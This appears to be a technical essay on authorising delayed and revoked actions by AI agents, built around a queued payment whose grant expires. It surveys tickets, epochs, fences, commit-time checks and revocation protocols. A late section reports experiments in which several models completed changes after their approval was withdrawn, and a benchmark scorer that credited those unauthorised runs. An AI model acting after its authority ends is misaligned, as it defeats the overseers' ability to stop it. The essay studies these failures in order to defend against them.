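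Retries are harder to fit into the design. SoundGate records an action as released before the tool performs it. If the worker gets permission at 09:55 but the payment system is down, SoundGate refuses a second request with the same key at 09:56 as a duplicate, although nobody has been paid. The worker could instead request permission once and keep retrying under that permission, but then a retry at 10:26 would go out without another check. If the queue started each retry as a new run, SoundGate would treat it as a different action even with the same key, and could release the payment twice.

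## What authority a delayed job should run under

Suppose the payment agent queues Mara's payment job at 09:55, while it has authority to pay. Mara's grant ends at 10:00, but the queue is so busy that a worker doesn't reach the job until 10:20. A worker with its own permanent account will pay anyway, so the company has to decide beforehand whether the worker should, and on whose authority.

### Postdated tickets in Kerberos

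Programmers ran into this problem long before AI agents existed. In *"Postdated" tickets?*, a message to the Kerberos mailing list, Stern (1988) asked for a ticket that would become valid ten hours later and expire ten hours after that. Stern wanted to build a batch queue, which accepts jobs now and runs them later, and each job would need to log in to a file server when it ran.

Version 5 of Kerberos has such tickets. Neuman (2005), in *Kerberos V5*, explains that valid tickets are dangerous to keep in a batch queue because thieves have longer to steal them. A *postdated ticket* is unusable when the key distribution centre (KDC) issues it. In Mara's case it would work like this:

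1. At 09:55 the payment agent asks the KDC for a ticket to the payment system that starts at 10:20, and stores it with the job.
2. The payment system must reject the ticket in this form, so a thief who copies it from the queue can't pay anyone with it.
3. At 10:20 the worker presents the ticket to the KDC, which checks that the start time has passed and that nobody has put the ticket on a list of cancelled tickets.
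4. If the ticket passes, the KDC issues a valid one and the worker pays.

If someone reports the theft before 10:20, the KDC will not validate the ticket for anybody. A report at 10:21 is too late, because the payment system will accept the validated ticket until it expires.

Neuman's standard has two passages on the end time of a postdated ticket that are hard to reconcile. One normally gives the ticket the remaining life of the ticket-granting ticket used to request it. If the ticket-granting ticket ends at 10:00 and the agent asks at 09:55 for a ticket starting at 10:20, the new ticket would get the remaining five minutes and run until 10:25. This copies a duration, which the monotonic limit is meant to prevent. The standard's general formula instead caps a requested end time at 10:00, before the postdated ticket starts. In any case, no postdated ticket may run past the ticket-granting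 ticket's final renewal date. If that date is also 10:00, the agent can't get a ticket for 10:20, so someone must have allowed the later time in advance.

Validation also doesn't require the KDC to consult the client's account record. As with a renewal, the KDC copies the old ticket's permissions by default. If the company dismissed Mara at 10:10 and closed her account without cancelling her tickets, the worker's ticket could still pass validation. The payment system can refuse postdated tickets, or accept them only for a certain period after the original login, the time of which each ticket records.

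### Checking at the start, at each access or at the end

In the paper on authorisation propagation, Tallam compares three times at which a system could check authority during a long workflow.

| Time of check | What the system does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Checks once, when the workflow starts | An agent may use access that someone has since withdrawn |
| Access | Checks each time an agent retrieves data | Work can stop halfway, and somebody may have to undo part of it |
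| Completion | Checks before it returns the results | The agent may do work whose results nobody is allowed to see |

Tallam mostly considers agents that read data, where a completion check makes sense. If an agent spends an hour on a report that Mara is no longer allowed to see, the system can withhold it. A payment takes effect before there is any result to return, so a completion check at 10:21 would only stop the worker from telling Mara that it had paid.

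Tallam calls access-time checking correct and favours it as a default, but says that no single policy is right for every organisation. The choice depends on the organisation's tolerance for risk, its operations and the rules it works under. More usefully, Tallam requires the organisation to make this choice deliberately rather than inherit it from the software. For example, a company that gives its queue workers a permanent account has chosen initiation-time checking, perhaps without anybody noticing.

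### Five rules for the payment at 10:20

Tallam's comparison leaves open what a worker should do when it finds that the authority has ended. There are at least five possible rules.

| Rule | What the job record must contain | What the worker does at 10:20 | How the rule tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the job | The end time of the grant, and whom to tell | Compares the end time with the clock, stops, and reports the unpaid invoice | A slow queue leaves legitimate invoices unpaid |
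| Honour the authority held at submission | The exact payment, trusted proof of when the queue accepted it, and the latest time it may run | Checks the proof and pays | An agent stockpiles jobs before its grant ends |
| Recheck present authority | The exact payment, and the identity and version of every grant in the chain | Asks an authorisation service for a new decision | The service is down, or the worker falls back on broader access |
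| Use a longer grant | The exact payment, and the identity of the longer grant | Obtains a short credential under that grant | The longer grant becomes the real time limit |
| Ask Mara again | A readable description of the payment, whom to ask, and how long to wait | Sets the job aside and sends Mara a prompt | Mara is away, or approves without reading |

Before applying any of these rules, the worker should look up the payment's idempotency key, in case an earlier attempt already paid the supplier.

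### The case for honouring the original instruction

The payment agent had a valid credential and requested a payment that Mara had approved, five minutes before the deadline. The delay came from the company's own queue. If the worker refuses the job, whether a supplier gets paid depends on how busy a server was that morning, and two payments queued in the same second can have different outcomes. A deadline for submitting is fair because the person who has to meet it can control when they submit. Many polling stations let people vote if they were in line at closing time for much the same reason.

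Mara may have meant "Pay approved invoices from 09:00 to 10:00" to limit when the agent may give instructions, as a bank branch's opening hours do, and not when money may leave the account. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) cites another 2026 draft that treats the delay between a person's authorisation and an agent's action as a distinct problem.

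The rule's weakness is that it lets an agent queue jobs to run long after its authorisation expires. At 09:59 a compromised planner could queue a payment for every day of the next month, and each would count as lawfully submitted. Each job therefore needs its own latest running time, say 10:30, which Mara or the company sets and the agent can't change. The gateway or the queue must also supply the proof of submission, because an agent could backdate its own.

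The record also has to specify exactly what the agent submitted. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) ties an authorisation to one specified operation, so that nobody can reuse it after changing an important parameter. A job to pay invoice 4417 to a particular account would lose its authority if someone edited the account number while it waited. "Pay whatever is due" would be a poor instruction to honour twenty minutes later, because the payments it covers change as new invoices arrive.

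### The case for refusing

Things can change while a job waits. Between 09:55 and 10:20, the supplier might withdraw the invoice, or a colleague might notice it is unpaid and pay it by hand. The company might dismiss Mara and want no more payments made from its account in her name. Surapani and colleagues add that the tools can change too, and they recommend a fresh approval when someone adds a tool or changes a tool's input format. A job queued before such a change may do something different when it runs.

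These examples support a time limit less than they seem to, because facts can also change before the deadline. If the supplier had withdrawn the invoice at 09:57, a payment at 09:58 would have been just as wrong, and Mara's deadline wouldn't have stopped it. The chance that facts have changed is a reason to recheck them before acting, even within the deadline.

The better argument for refusing is that it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change. A recheck at 10:20 detects Mara's dismissal only if somebody has recorded it and the record has reached the authorisation service. To enforce an end time, the worker needs only the job record and a clock. Mara chose 10:00 as the time when she could stop watching. If payments can go out late, she has to keep watching until the queue is empty, and she may not be able to see the queue.

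Refusing a job does little harm if people hear about it. Mara can approve the invoice again in a minute, whereas the company may never recover a payment to a fraudulent account. But a refusal can cause a duplicate. If the worker drops the job without marking it as finished and the planner submits the invoice again the next day, a restarted queue could deliver both jobs. The worker should record the refusal permanently, under the same idempotency key, before it reports the invoice as unpaid.

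### Rechecking present authority

"Present authority" could mean several things at 10:20. Mara's grant to the planner has ended, so checking that grant alone has the same result as refusing the job. The result differs if Mara extended the grant at 10:05, or if the company counts her own permission to pay invoices, which she still has as an employee. Counting her own permission is risky because it would let any job she ever delegated run for as long as she worked there. The recheck should therefore look for a current grant to the agents, not just for a current employee.

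*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* describes a precise way to make the comparison. The system keeps a number, the *authority epoch*, which goes up by one whenever a re-evaluation changes what an agent may do. Each job carries the epoch that was current when it was authorised. If the epoch has changed by the time the job reaches the enforcement point, the system rejects the job, and the worker may ask for a new decision under the current rules.

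Comparing epochs catches a case that checking for an active grant would miss. Suppose the epoch is 7 when the agent queues the job. Mara revokes the grant at 09:57 because an invoice looks suspicious, which makes the epoch 8. She restores the grant at 09:59 after removing that invoice, which makes the epoch 9. A worker that starts at 09:59:30 and checks only whether the grant is active would run the old job. Under the epoch check, the job needs a new decision because 7 doesn't match 9. This check also rejects some jobs needlessly. If Mara had only raised the spending cap, the epoch would still have changed and the job would have been rejected, because the epoch doesn't show whether authority grew or shrank.

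The worker should also check the end time, because the epoch changes only when the system re-evaluates the agent's authority, and some installations may not do so at exactly 10:00.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* likewise recommends recording which version of a grant authorised an operation. It also suggests reserving part of a shared allowance for each operation before it runs. If Mara's agents may spend €20,000 and the queue holds €3,000 of payments, only €17,000 should be available for new payments. If the worker refuses a job that nobody has attempted, the money reserved for it can become available again.

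Some systems apply different rules to different parts of one job. *Nexus* (2026), which describes software for running agents across several devices, reports a test in which an agent must read a file and then write one. In six runs, the researchers removed the agent's access to the workspace after the system had queued the read. In all six, the read finished under the earlier authorisation, but the run failed before creating the write command, so no output file appeared.

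That was a sensible result for a read followed by a write, but the dividing line in the test was whether a command was already in the queue, not how much harm it could do. If the same rule applied to Mara's job, the payment queued at 09:55 would go ahead and the harmless step of marking the invoice as paid would fail. A payment system should recheck the payment itself. (The check can still come too early if the worker then pauses, and closing that gap takes a fence at the system that makes the payment.)

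Rechecks also fail if the software can continue without completing them. Tallam reports a fault in a commercial AI platform, where a gateway was supposed to limit each user to one workspace. When the gateway couldn't link a session to its workspace, it silently treated the user as logged in to the whole system, even though nobody had attacked it. Engineers fixed the fault by making the request fail instead. A queue worker that falls back on its service account when it can't confirm Mara's grant would have the same fault.

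### Obtaining a new credential under a longer grant

If the company expects payments to run late, it can give the worker a separate grant. Mara's grant lets the agents choose and queue payments until 10:00, and the worker's grant lets it complete queued payments until, say, 11:00. At 10:20 the worker asks for a credential that lasts a minute or two and covers only this payment. Kaul and colleagues propose the same structure for scheduled agents, with a long-lived standing delegation that can only produce short-lived grants.

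Surapani and colleagues separate the identity a program uses to log in from the authority to act, which an issuer grants only after examining the user, the policy and the proposed call. A worker could then keep a permanent login without permanent permission to pay.

IETF contributors disagree about who should hold the long-lived refresh tokens. According to Sweeney, a draft by Zhu would give agents their own refresh tokens so they can work while the user is offline. Sweeney would instead keep the refresh tokens in a vault on a *delegation server*. The agent presents a short-lived token to that server, which makes the call and returns only the response. The vault seems safer for a queue because a thief would find no long-lived credential in the job record, but every delayed payment then depends on the delegation server.

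Under Sweeney's protocol, the payment agent couldn't leave its own token in the queue for the worker. The token works only with the agent's private key, agents should create a new key for each session, and the server should invalidate an agent's tokens when the agent stops. The worker therefore needs a delegation in its own name.

The job record has to name the longer grant when the agent queues the job, so that the worker can't pay Mara's invoice under a colleague's grant instead. Even with the right grant, the company should acknowledge that payments can now continue until 11:00. The 10:00 deadline still usefully limits what the agents can start, but Mara can no longer rely on it as the time when payments stop.

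### Asking Mara again through a backchannel

The remaining option is to ask Mara, who may be in a meeting and won't have the agent's program open. Sweeney's draft uses *Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication* (CIBA), an OpenID standard from 2021, to reach her. An ordinary OAuth request sends the user's web browser to a login page. With CIBA, a program contacts the login server directly, and the server then contacts the user on a device she has already registered, such as her phone.

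At 10:20 the worker would request authority to pay one invoice. Sweeney requires new consent when a grant has expired, so the delegation server would send the request to Mara's phone. If she approves it at 10:22, the server issues a token, and the worker either receives it in a notification or polls for it. The recommended lifetime is 15 minutes and the maximum is an hour. That is longer than one payment needs, but a token can also limit the number of calls, and here the limit should be one.

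The server must keep a record of each approval for at least 90 days, with the user, the agent, the permissions, the times and the delegation chain. None of the required fields identifies the job. Unless the permission itself specifies invoice 4417, an auditor would see that Mara approved a payment at 10:22 but not that it was the one from 09:55. The prompt should also identify the invoice and state that the payment is late and why. Otherwise Mara may mistake it for a second invoice, or approve it by reflex.

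The draft requires a revocation to disable a token within one second and everything derived from it within five. The server must also return an error for any request in progress. If the server has already passed the payment to the bank when Mara issues the revocation, the worker gets an error for a payment that succeeds, which could mislead it.

Sweeney's protocol is a long way from a standard. In September 2026 the IETF's tracker listed the draft as an individual submission, still at version 00, with no publication stream. Its state was "I-D Exists", which means little more than that someone has submitted it. The draft is due to expire on 29 January 2027. Sweeney directs discussion to the IETF's working group on identity for software workloads, and counts several dozen individual drafts on some part of agent identity or delegation.

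Asking Mara again works for one late payment but not for 300. If the workers fail for an hour and then restart, her phone could receive a prompt for every job in the queue. A single list of the late payments, with the total at the top, would be easier to review. The company also has to decide how to treat a request that gets no answer, and for payments it should treat it as a refusal.

If Mara's grant doesn't specify which rule applies, the best default for a payment is to refuse it, then send her one message covering everything left unpaid. If she intended 10:00 as a deadline for submission, the grant should state that and set a second deadline for making the payments, and the worker should still check for revocations again before it pays. Running under the original authority without a recheck is reasonable for work that is easy to repeat and harms nobody if it is out of date, such as regenerating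 a monthly summary from files the agent has already read.

### Turning a job away at the start

The queue could have avoided the problem by refusing the job at 09:55. *Admission control* means accepting a job only if it should finish in the time available. If *t* is the time of submission, *W* the expected wait, *R* the time for every permitted attempt and the pauses between them, and *E* the end of the grant, the queue accepts the job when

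*t* + *W* + *R* ≤ *E*

Suppose the wait is one minute, each attempt takes up to 30 seconds, and the pauses between attempts start at one minute and double each time, as in the earlier retry schedule.

| Attempts allowed | Latest finish if queued at 09:55 | Latest time to queue the job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:56:30 | 09:58:30 |
| 2 | 09:58:00 | 09:57:00 |
| 3 | 10:00:30 | 09:54:30 |
| 6 | 10:30:00 | 09:25:00 |

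At 09:55 the queue could accept Mara's job with one retry but not with two. If the company requires all five retries, the queue has to reject the job. The payment agent then finds out while Mara's grant is still in force and can ask her for more time immediately.

This depends on a good estimate of the wait, which is hard to make. Suppose 95 jobs in 100 wait one minute and the other five wait 25 minutes. The average is 2.2 minutes, so a queue that relies on the average will accept a single-attempt job at 09:55 because its estimated finish is before 09:58. One such job in twenty will reach a worker at 10:20, as Mara's did. If the queue uses the 25-minute wait instead, it has to refuse everything after 09:34:30, and Mara loses over 40% of her hour to guard against a delay that most jobs don't have.

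Long waits also tend to cluster. When the workers fail, every job in the queue is late, including those the queue accepted because the morning had been quiet. Jobs that involve a language model are even harder to predict, since the model may need three tool calls one day and thirty the next. Admission control reduces the number of jobs that run out of time, but the worker still needs a rule for the rest.

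### Undoing a job that stopped halfway

Refusing a job is simple if it hasn't started. Suppose the job pays an American supplier in three steps. The worker reserves €500 in the company's account at 09:58 and uses it to buy dollars at 09:59. It is about to send the dollars when its authorisation expires at 10:00. If the payment system refuses the last step, the company owns dollars it doesn't want and the supplier hasn't been paid.

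In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a method for handling such cases in database operations that took too long to run as a single unit. They called the long operation a *saga* and divided it into steps, each with a *compensating action* that reverses its effect. Either all the steps finish, or the system runs the compensating actions for the finished steps in reverse order. Here the worker would sell the dollars and then release the reservation.

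Compensation doesn't restore the earlier state exactly. The dollars might sell for €497, in which case undoing the job would cost the company €3, and someone must have the authority to accept that loss. Mara's grant has expired by 10:01, so it can't provide that authority. If the system let agents "clean up" under an expired grant, an attacker who controlled the payment agent could get a transfer through just by describing it as a refund.

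Creating the authority for cleaning up before the job starts is safer. When the worker reserves the money, the issuer can also record a permission to sell those dollars back into the same account and release that reservation, once each, until noon. This permission can't be an ordinary child of a grant that ends at 10:00, because it would expire then too. Either Mara's grant has to include it as a separate term with its own end time, or the company's finance department has to grant it. The permission should run well past the payment deadline, because the compensating actions may also have to wait in a queue and be retried.

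A separate service should hold the permission if possible. The payment agent could probably undo its own work without harm when a grant merely expires, but if Mara revokes the grant because someone has taken over the agent, the agent should not be able to sell the company's dollars.

Finishing a late job is sometimes better than undoing it. If the supplier is expecting the money and only the transfer remains, Mara may prefer a payment at 10:01 to a €3 loss and an angry phone call. Garcia-Molina and Salem also allowed a saga to continue from a saved point instead of undoing its completed steps. But continuing after 10:00 means making the payment that the deadline was supposed to stop, so the job needs authorisation under one of the other rules, such as a submission deadline that Mara agreed to or a new approval.

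The simplest solution is to leave less to undo. A reservation that expires automatically after an hour needs no cleanup, and so no authority. The worker can also check that enough time remains to send the dollars before it buys them. Irreversible steps should come last. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that compensation can't undo a disclosure to an outsider. If the worker emails the supplier at 09:59 to say that the money is on its way, after ten it can only send a correction, which also requires authority.

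## Checking again when an effect becomes final

A worker can follow any of these rules for late jobs and still pay after Mara's grant has ended, because it checks her authority in one step and the payment system sends the money in another. Suppose the worker confirms at 09:56:58 that the grant is in force. Mara revokes it at 09:57:00, and the payment system reaches the commit point at 09:57:02. The check was correct when the worker made it, but the money was sent four seconds later, after the grant had ended.

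Moving the check later shortens this gap but can't remove it, because the program can still pause between the check and the payment. The gap closes only when the payment system checks the authority and commits the payment in a single indivisible step. A database can do this with a lock. The payment system locks the record of Mara's grant, reads it, commits the payment and releases the lock. Revoking the grant requires the same lock, so a revocation either comes first and the payment fails, or comes after a payment that was still authorised.

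### Numbered epochs and fences

A lock works if the payment system stores the grants itself. If the issuer keeps them on another server, the payment system can combine the epoch numbers described earlier with a fence. For example, when Mara revokes a grant whose queued jobs carry epoch 7, the issuer retires that epoch and tells the payment system to refuse anything from it. This instruction is the *fence*. The payment system stores it in the same database as its payments and reads it in the transaction that commits each payment.

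| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:55:00 | The payment agent queues a job under epoch 7 | The job waits |
| 09:57:00 | The issuer retires epoch 7 | No agent can get a new credential under it |
| 09:57:01 | Another worker presents a payment from epoch 7 | The payment system accepts it |
| 09:57:02 | The payment system installs the fence | Epoch 7 is closed |
| 10:04:00 | A worker presents the job from 09:55 | The payment system refuses it |

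The payment at 09:57:01 went through after Mara's revocation because the payment system hadn't yet installed the fence. A fence can't prevent the delay between revocation and installation, but once it is installed, the system refuses every job from epoch 7, however long a worker was paused. The system doesn't need to compare clocks with the issuer, because its own log shows whether each payment came before or after the fence.

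An expiry time can act as a fence set in advance if the payment system checks it against the clock in the same transaction as the payment. The limit is then only as accurate as that clock.

### Commit-time authorisation

A live grant isn't enough to justify a payment if the invoice has changed since Mara approved it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a fuller rule called *commit-time authorisation*, which requires at least one complete justification to cover the exact effect at the commit point. For invoice 4417, that justification would have five parts.

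| Part | What must be true when the payment commits |
|---|---|
| Live grant | Mara's approval has not expired, and she has not revoked it |
| Current premises | The invoice is still the version she approved |
| Completed dependencies | Any second approval that the company requires has arrived |
| Exact binding | The request names the same invoice, account and amount |
| Eligible path | Nobody has cancelled or replaced the job |

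All five parts must belong to the same justification. Suppose Mara approves version 1 of an invoice, for €500. The supplier raises it to €900 in version 2, and a colleague approves that version but later withdraws the approval. A careless check might look for any live approval and find Mara's, then look for any approval that names the current version and find the colleague's. Both findings are accurate, but nobody currently approves a payment of €900. Commit-time authorisation rejects this mixture because every claim must identify the approval it belongs to. If the colleague's approval were still live, it would be enough by itself, even though Mara's was out of date.

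Santos-Grueiro's design, CommitGate, is a program in front of the system that performs the effect. It collects signed claims from the services responsible for each fact and looks for a complete justification. The system behind it then checks again in the transaction that makes the effect permanent.

When a different server holds the approvals, that server can issue a single-use permit for one exact payment, and the payment system uses up the permit in the transaction that pays. The permit can outlive Mara's revocation. If it lasts *τ* seconds and each server's clock is within *ε* seconds of the true time, the payment may commit up to

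*τ* + 2*ε*

seconds after the server issued the permit. With a ten-second permit and clocks accurate to one second, that is twelve seconds.

Shorter permits reduce this exposure but more often expire before they can be used. In one test, sixteen workers shared a client program that took a median of 342 milliseconds to use a permit, so almost none of their 100-millisecond permits worked. In a later test on cloud servers, each worker had its own process, and at least 95.5% of permits with the same lifetime succeeded when the workers weren't competing to change the same record.

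### Testing the gap

Santos-Grueiro tested several defences by withdrawing an approval just after a check had passed. Checking the approval again before the write didn't help if the check and the write were separate steps. The unauthorised write went through in all 15 runs of each such design. With CommitGate and a single-use permit, it went through in none of the 15 runs. Santos-Grueiro timed each withdrawal to fall between the check and the write, so these results show that the failure can happen but not how often it does in practice.

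Some published software faults suggest that the wider problem also occurs outside laboratories. Santos-Grueiro found 17 security advisories for the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code in which an approval didn't cover what the software then did. In five of them, something had changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, and the approval had never covered the action. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common such faults are across the industry.

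Santos-Grueiro tested a seemingly simpler approach, telling the agent when its authority ends and relying on it to stop. The instructions given to the five models allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During each task, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The figures show how often the agent finished the task anyway, without authority, when the service had no protection.

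| Model | No signal | Agent receives a notice | Agent can look up the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused to answer in the remaining runs. Notices worked well for the three strongest models. A status tool helped much less, because most of the models often didn't consult it after the change. Even a good notice can come too late. In twelve of Qwen's fifteen failures, the model had sent the final request together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive. Agents should get notices because they waste less work with them, but the payment system still has to check.

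Ordinary measures of success can miss these failures. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable grant to three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench and revoked it just before the agent's first change. Four of the models still made the change in all twelve of their unprotected runs, and the benchmark's scorer gave every run full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of roughly 50 milliseconds. A badly chosen premise is a bigger problem than this delay, because it can block actions that were already approved. In one test, each of the five models requested two writes together, both approved against version 7 of a record. The first write moved the record to version 8, so the service refused the second. Similarly, if the company tied each of Mara's approvals to the version of its whole accounts ledger,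 her first payment would block the other eleven. The premise for each payment should cover only the facts that matter to it, such as the invoice and the supplier's bank details.

The design also comes with machine-checked proofs that no effect commits without a complete justification. The proofs assume that every effect passes through the protected system, that the policy lists every relevant fact, and that the services supplying the claims are honest. The first assumption would fail if a forgotten API key still gave direct access to the bank.

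### When the outcome is unknown

A check at the commit point doesn't solve the problem of lost replies. Suppose the worker sends a payment at 09:58, gets no reply, and finds no record of it at 09:59. If it then sends a replacement under a new idempotency key, it could pay the supplier twice on one approval, because the first request may only be delayed.

Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, deal with this by treating a replacement as a question of authority and not only of delivery. Their system reserves one use of the approval before the worker sends anything. It then follows three rules:

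- At the commit point, the request must match what the user approved, and any facts that the approval depends on must still hold.
- While the outcome is unknown, the use stays reserved, and nobody can issue a replacement.
- The system releases the use, or transfers it to one replacement, only after proof that the first request had no effect and a *delivery fence* that stops it from ever having one.

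In Mara's case, the delivery fence requires the worker to have the payment system permanently close the slow request before the worker sends a replacement. If the request commits before it is closed, the worker learns that the supplier has been paid. Otherwise the request fails when it arrives, and the worker can safely send a single replacement.

For this to work, the payment provider must give each request a stable identity, offer a way to close a request without any chance that it is also committed, reliably report which of the two happened, and keep that record for as long as recovery might take. If any of these is missing, AID-Guard leaves the use reserved and allows neither a retry nor a replacement. The supplier may then have to wait until somebody investigates.

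AID-Guard doesn't recall a payment it has already submitted. With a provider that accepts requests separately, a revocation blocks the payment only if it is recorded before submission. A later revocation only prevents further authority, and the company still has to find out what happened to the submitted payment.

Tong and colleagues tested the design on two real services, Stripe for payments (in test mode) and Resend for email. All 210 of the main Stripe trials gave the expected result. In 40 further sequences, 30 with Stripe and ten with Resend, the provider closed the first request before a replacement went through, and none produced a duplicate. The researchers also sent Stripe a confirmation and a cancellation at the same moment, 30 times. Stripe processed the cancellation first every time, so the test did not show what happens when the confirmation comes first. Resend keeps its record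 of used keys for 24 hours, which limits how long the fence is reliable there.

In the prototype, AID-Guard more than doubled the median time for a normal operation, from 2.9 to 6.8 seconds. Most of the extra time came from repeated authorisation checks and saving records to disk. Proving that a request had no effect took 14.5 seconds on average.

The strictest setting, which required each request to match a pre-approved list exactly, also stopped agents from finishing legitimate work. Of 48 ordinary tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 41 without AID-Guard and 20 with it, while Qwen3 Max completed 42 without it and 25 with it. Most of these additional failures occurred because the agent called a permitted function with inputs slightly different from those approved. That would matter less for Mara, whose invoices have fixed numbers and amounts, than for someone who asks an agent to plan a trip.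 When the researchers gave an attacker complete control of the agent's requests, AID-Guard blocked all 44 attacks and allowed all 44 matching legitimate requests.

### Why cancelling every descendant is too blunt

The designs by Santos-Grueiro and by Tong and colleagues determine whether a single effect may go ahead. But when Mara revokes a grant, she wants to know that nothing more will happen under it anywhere. An obvious approach is to follow the delegation chain down from the planner and cancel every agent below it.

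*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* gives a counterexample in which two grants share a worker. Suppose a currency agent converts money for Mara's planner and a colleague's. Mara's grant has left a payment in the currency agent's queue, and cancelling her planner won't remove it. Deleting the currency agent would also stop the colleague's valid payments. If the company leaves the agent running and does nothing else, Mara's old payment may go through because the colleague's grant still authorises the agent.

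The company therefore has to decide which agents lose their authority and, separately, what happens to work already under way. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, answer the first question by treating delegations as arrows in a graph. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path leads to it from a trusted starting point. When somebody withdraws a delegation, the agents that lose authority are

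(agents reachable before) − (agents reachable after removing that arrow)

The currency agent therefore keeps working as long as the colleague's delegation remains valid. Without that delegation, it would lose its authority, and so would any sub-agents that depend on it, including those at other companies. A system that cancels only the agents in its own records would miss the ones elsewhere.

A system has to evaluate simultaneous withdrawals together. Suppose Mara and her colleague both withdraw at the same time. Removing both arrows makes the currency agent unreachable, but removing either one alone leaves it reachable through the other. A system that considered each withdrawal separately and then combined the results would therefore cancel nothing.

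Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each on LangGraph. Their rule kept all 320 shared agents that cancelling every descendant would have stopped, but because of the repeats, these represent far fewer than 320 different situations. The rule assumes that one valid path is enough, so it doesn't fit a payment that needs two people's approval. The researchers leave the delivery of revocations to other systems.

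To apply a rule like this, a company has to keep a history of its grants as well as a list of current permissions. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export before the organisation revokes its grant to the agent's manager. If the agent's authority came only through the manager, the export must not run. If the organisation had also authorised the agent directly, the export may go ahead. Permissions before the revocation are identical in both cases, so nobody could tell the cases apart from a list of who can do what.

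Keeping the necessary history takes little storage: about 100 bits in the worst case for a system with ten agents and one permission, by the researchers' count. But the history can be lost, for instance if someone condenses the log into a summary for a language model. Choi and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 32 pairs of cases that needed opposite answers. It got both answers right in 30 pairs with the full history and in none with a short summary, which was inevitable because the two summaries in each pair were identical. In a separate test with a Qwen model, a check outside the model blocked all eight unauthorised actions the model attempted, while an advisory version of the check let all eight through.

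### Closing a grant everywhere

VERA would let the currency agent keep working for the colleague, but it doesn't specify what should happen to the payment already in the agent's queue. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* proposes a protocol for that. The protocol aims to reach *root-scoped quiescence*, a state in which one root grant can no longer cause any new effect, even though the same agents may still be working under other grants. If Mara revokes her grant at 09:57, the protocol runs as follows.

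1. **Retire the epoch.** The issuer moves Mara's grant from epoch 7 to epoch 8. In the same transaction, it fixes the list of systems that work under the grant could reach and the list of messages already travelling between them.
2. **Stop new issuance.** From then on, the issuer refuses to create, renew or widen any credential that depends on epoch 7. Workers that already hold one can still use it for the moment.
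3. **Install the fences.** Each system that can perform an effect installs its own fence. It must list every payment accepted under epoch 7 that was still open when the epoch ended, and every one accepted between then and the fence, with a receipt for each.
4. **Account for work in transit.** Each message on the fixed list needs exactly one recorded ending. Its destination accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it passed a deadline that the destination enforces.
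5. **Issue a certificate.** Every system signs a report on its part. A verifier combines the reports, and issues a certificate only if nothing is missing or open.

The fourth step is needed because agents can all accurately report empty queues while a payment is still in transit. Suppose the payment agent sends a foreign invoice to the currency agent, then reports that its queue is empty. If the currency agent reported an empty queue before the invoice arrived, both reports are correct but neither includes the invoice. Comparing message totals wouldn't be reliable either, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out, so the protocol gives every message its own identifier.

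The shared currency agent can carry on with the colleague's payments throughout. If the colleague's grant also covers one of Mara's unfinished jobs, the company can move the job to that grant, but only by making a fresh authorisation decision, not just by relabelling the job. The move must happen in one step, leave the operation unchanged and produce a receipt. If a payment needs both people's authority, it can't continue on the colleague's alone.

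The certificate means only that, within the listed systems, no further payment can begin under the old epoch. A payment accepted at 09:57:01, before the fence, still stands, and reversing it takes separate authority, as with any compensating action. The certificate also does not show whether the supplier got the right amount.

### Three possible verdicts

The verifier can return one of three results.

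| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | The evidence is complete, and no route to a new effect remains | Every fence is in place, and every message has an ending |
| Not quiescent | The verifier has found something still open | Mara's payment is in the currency agent's queue |
| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory | The currency agent's company hasn't replied |

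If the verifier has a record of an open payment and is also missing a report, it returns "not quiescent", because one open payment is enough to rule out quiescence. Waiting alone never turns either negative result into a positive one. An engineer who gets no reply from the currency agent's company for an hour may stop trying, but the verdict stays "indeterminate", and a permanent network failure could keep it there forever. That seems right for payments, since a late certificate is a nuisance, but a false one might lead Mara to pay the same invoice again by another route.

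### Testing the fence

The researchers implemented the protocol as a program that keeps its records in a local file. They ran 17 test cases, and all 17 matched the outcomes they had written down beforehand. In the most informative cases, the controller cancelled an effect that a separate worker process had already scheduled. The worker acknowledged the cancellation and then tried to perform the effect anyway.

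| What the controller had done | Late effects accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the work | 2 of 2 |
| Cancelled it and retired the epoch, without a fence | 1 of 1 |
| Cancelled it, retired the epoch and installed a fence | 0 of 2 |
| Installed a fence, after which the system restarted | 0 of 1 |
| Installed a fence, with a process still running from before the epoch changed | 0 of 1 |

The work had the same timing in the first three rows, so the fence explains the difference between them. Retiring the epoch stopped new credentials but did not stop an effect that was already scheduled, as with the payment at 09:57:01. The other cases included missing fences, messages in transit and jobs that moved to another grant. In both cases with missing evidence, the verifier returned "indeterminate".

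A checking program that shared no code with the controller agreed with all 17 results. The researchers then altered recorded runs in 44 ways, for example by moving a message past the end of the epoch, and recomputed the hashes so that the records still looked intact. The checker rejected all 44.

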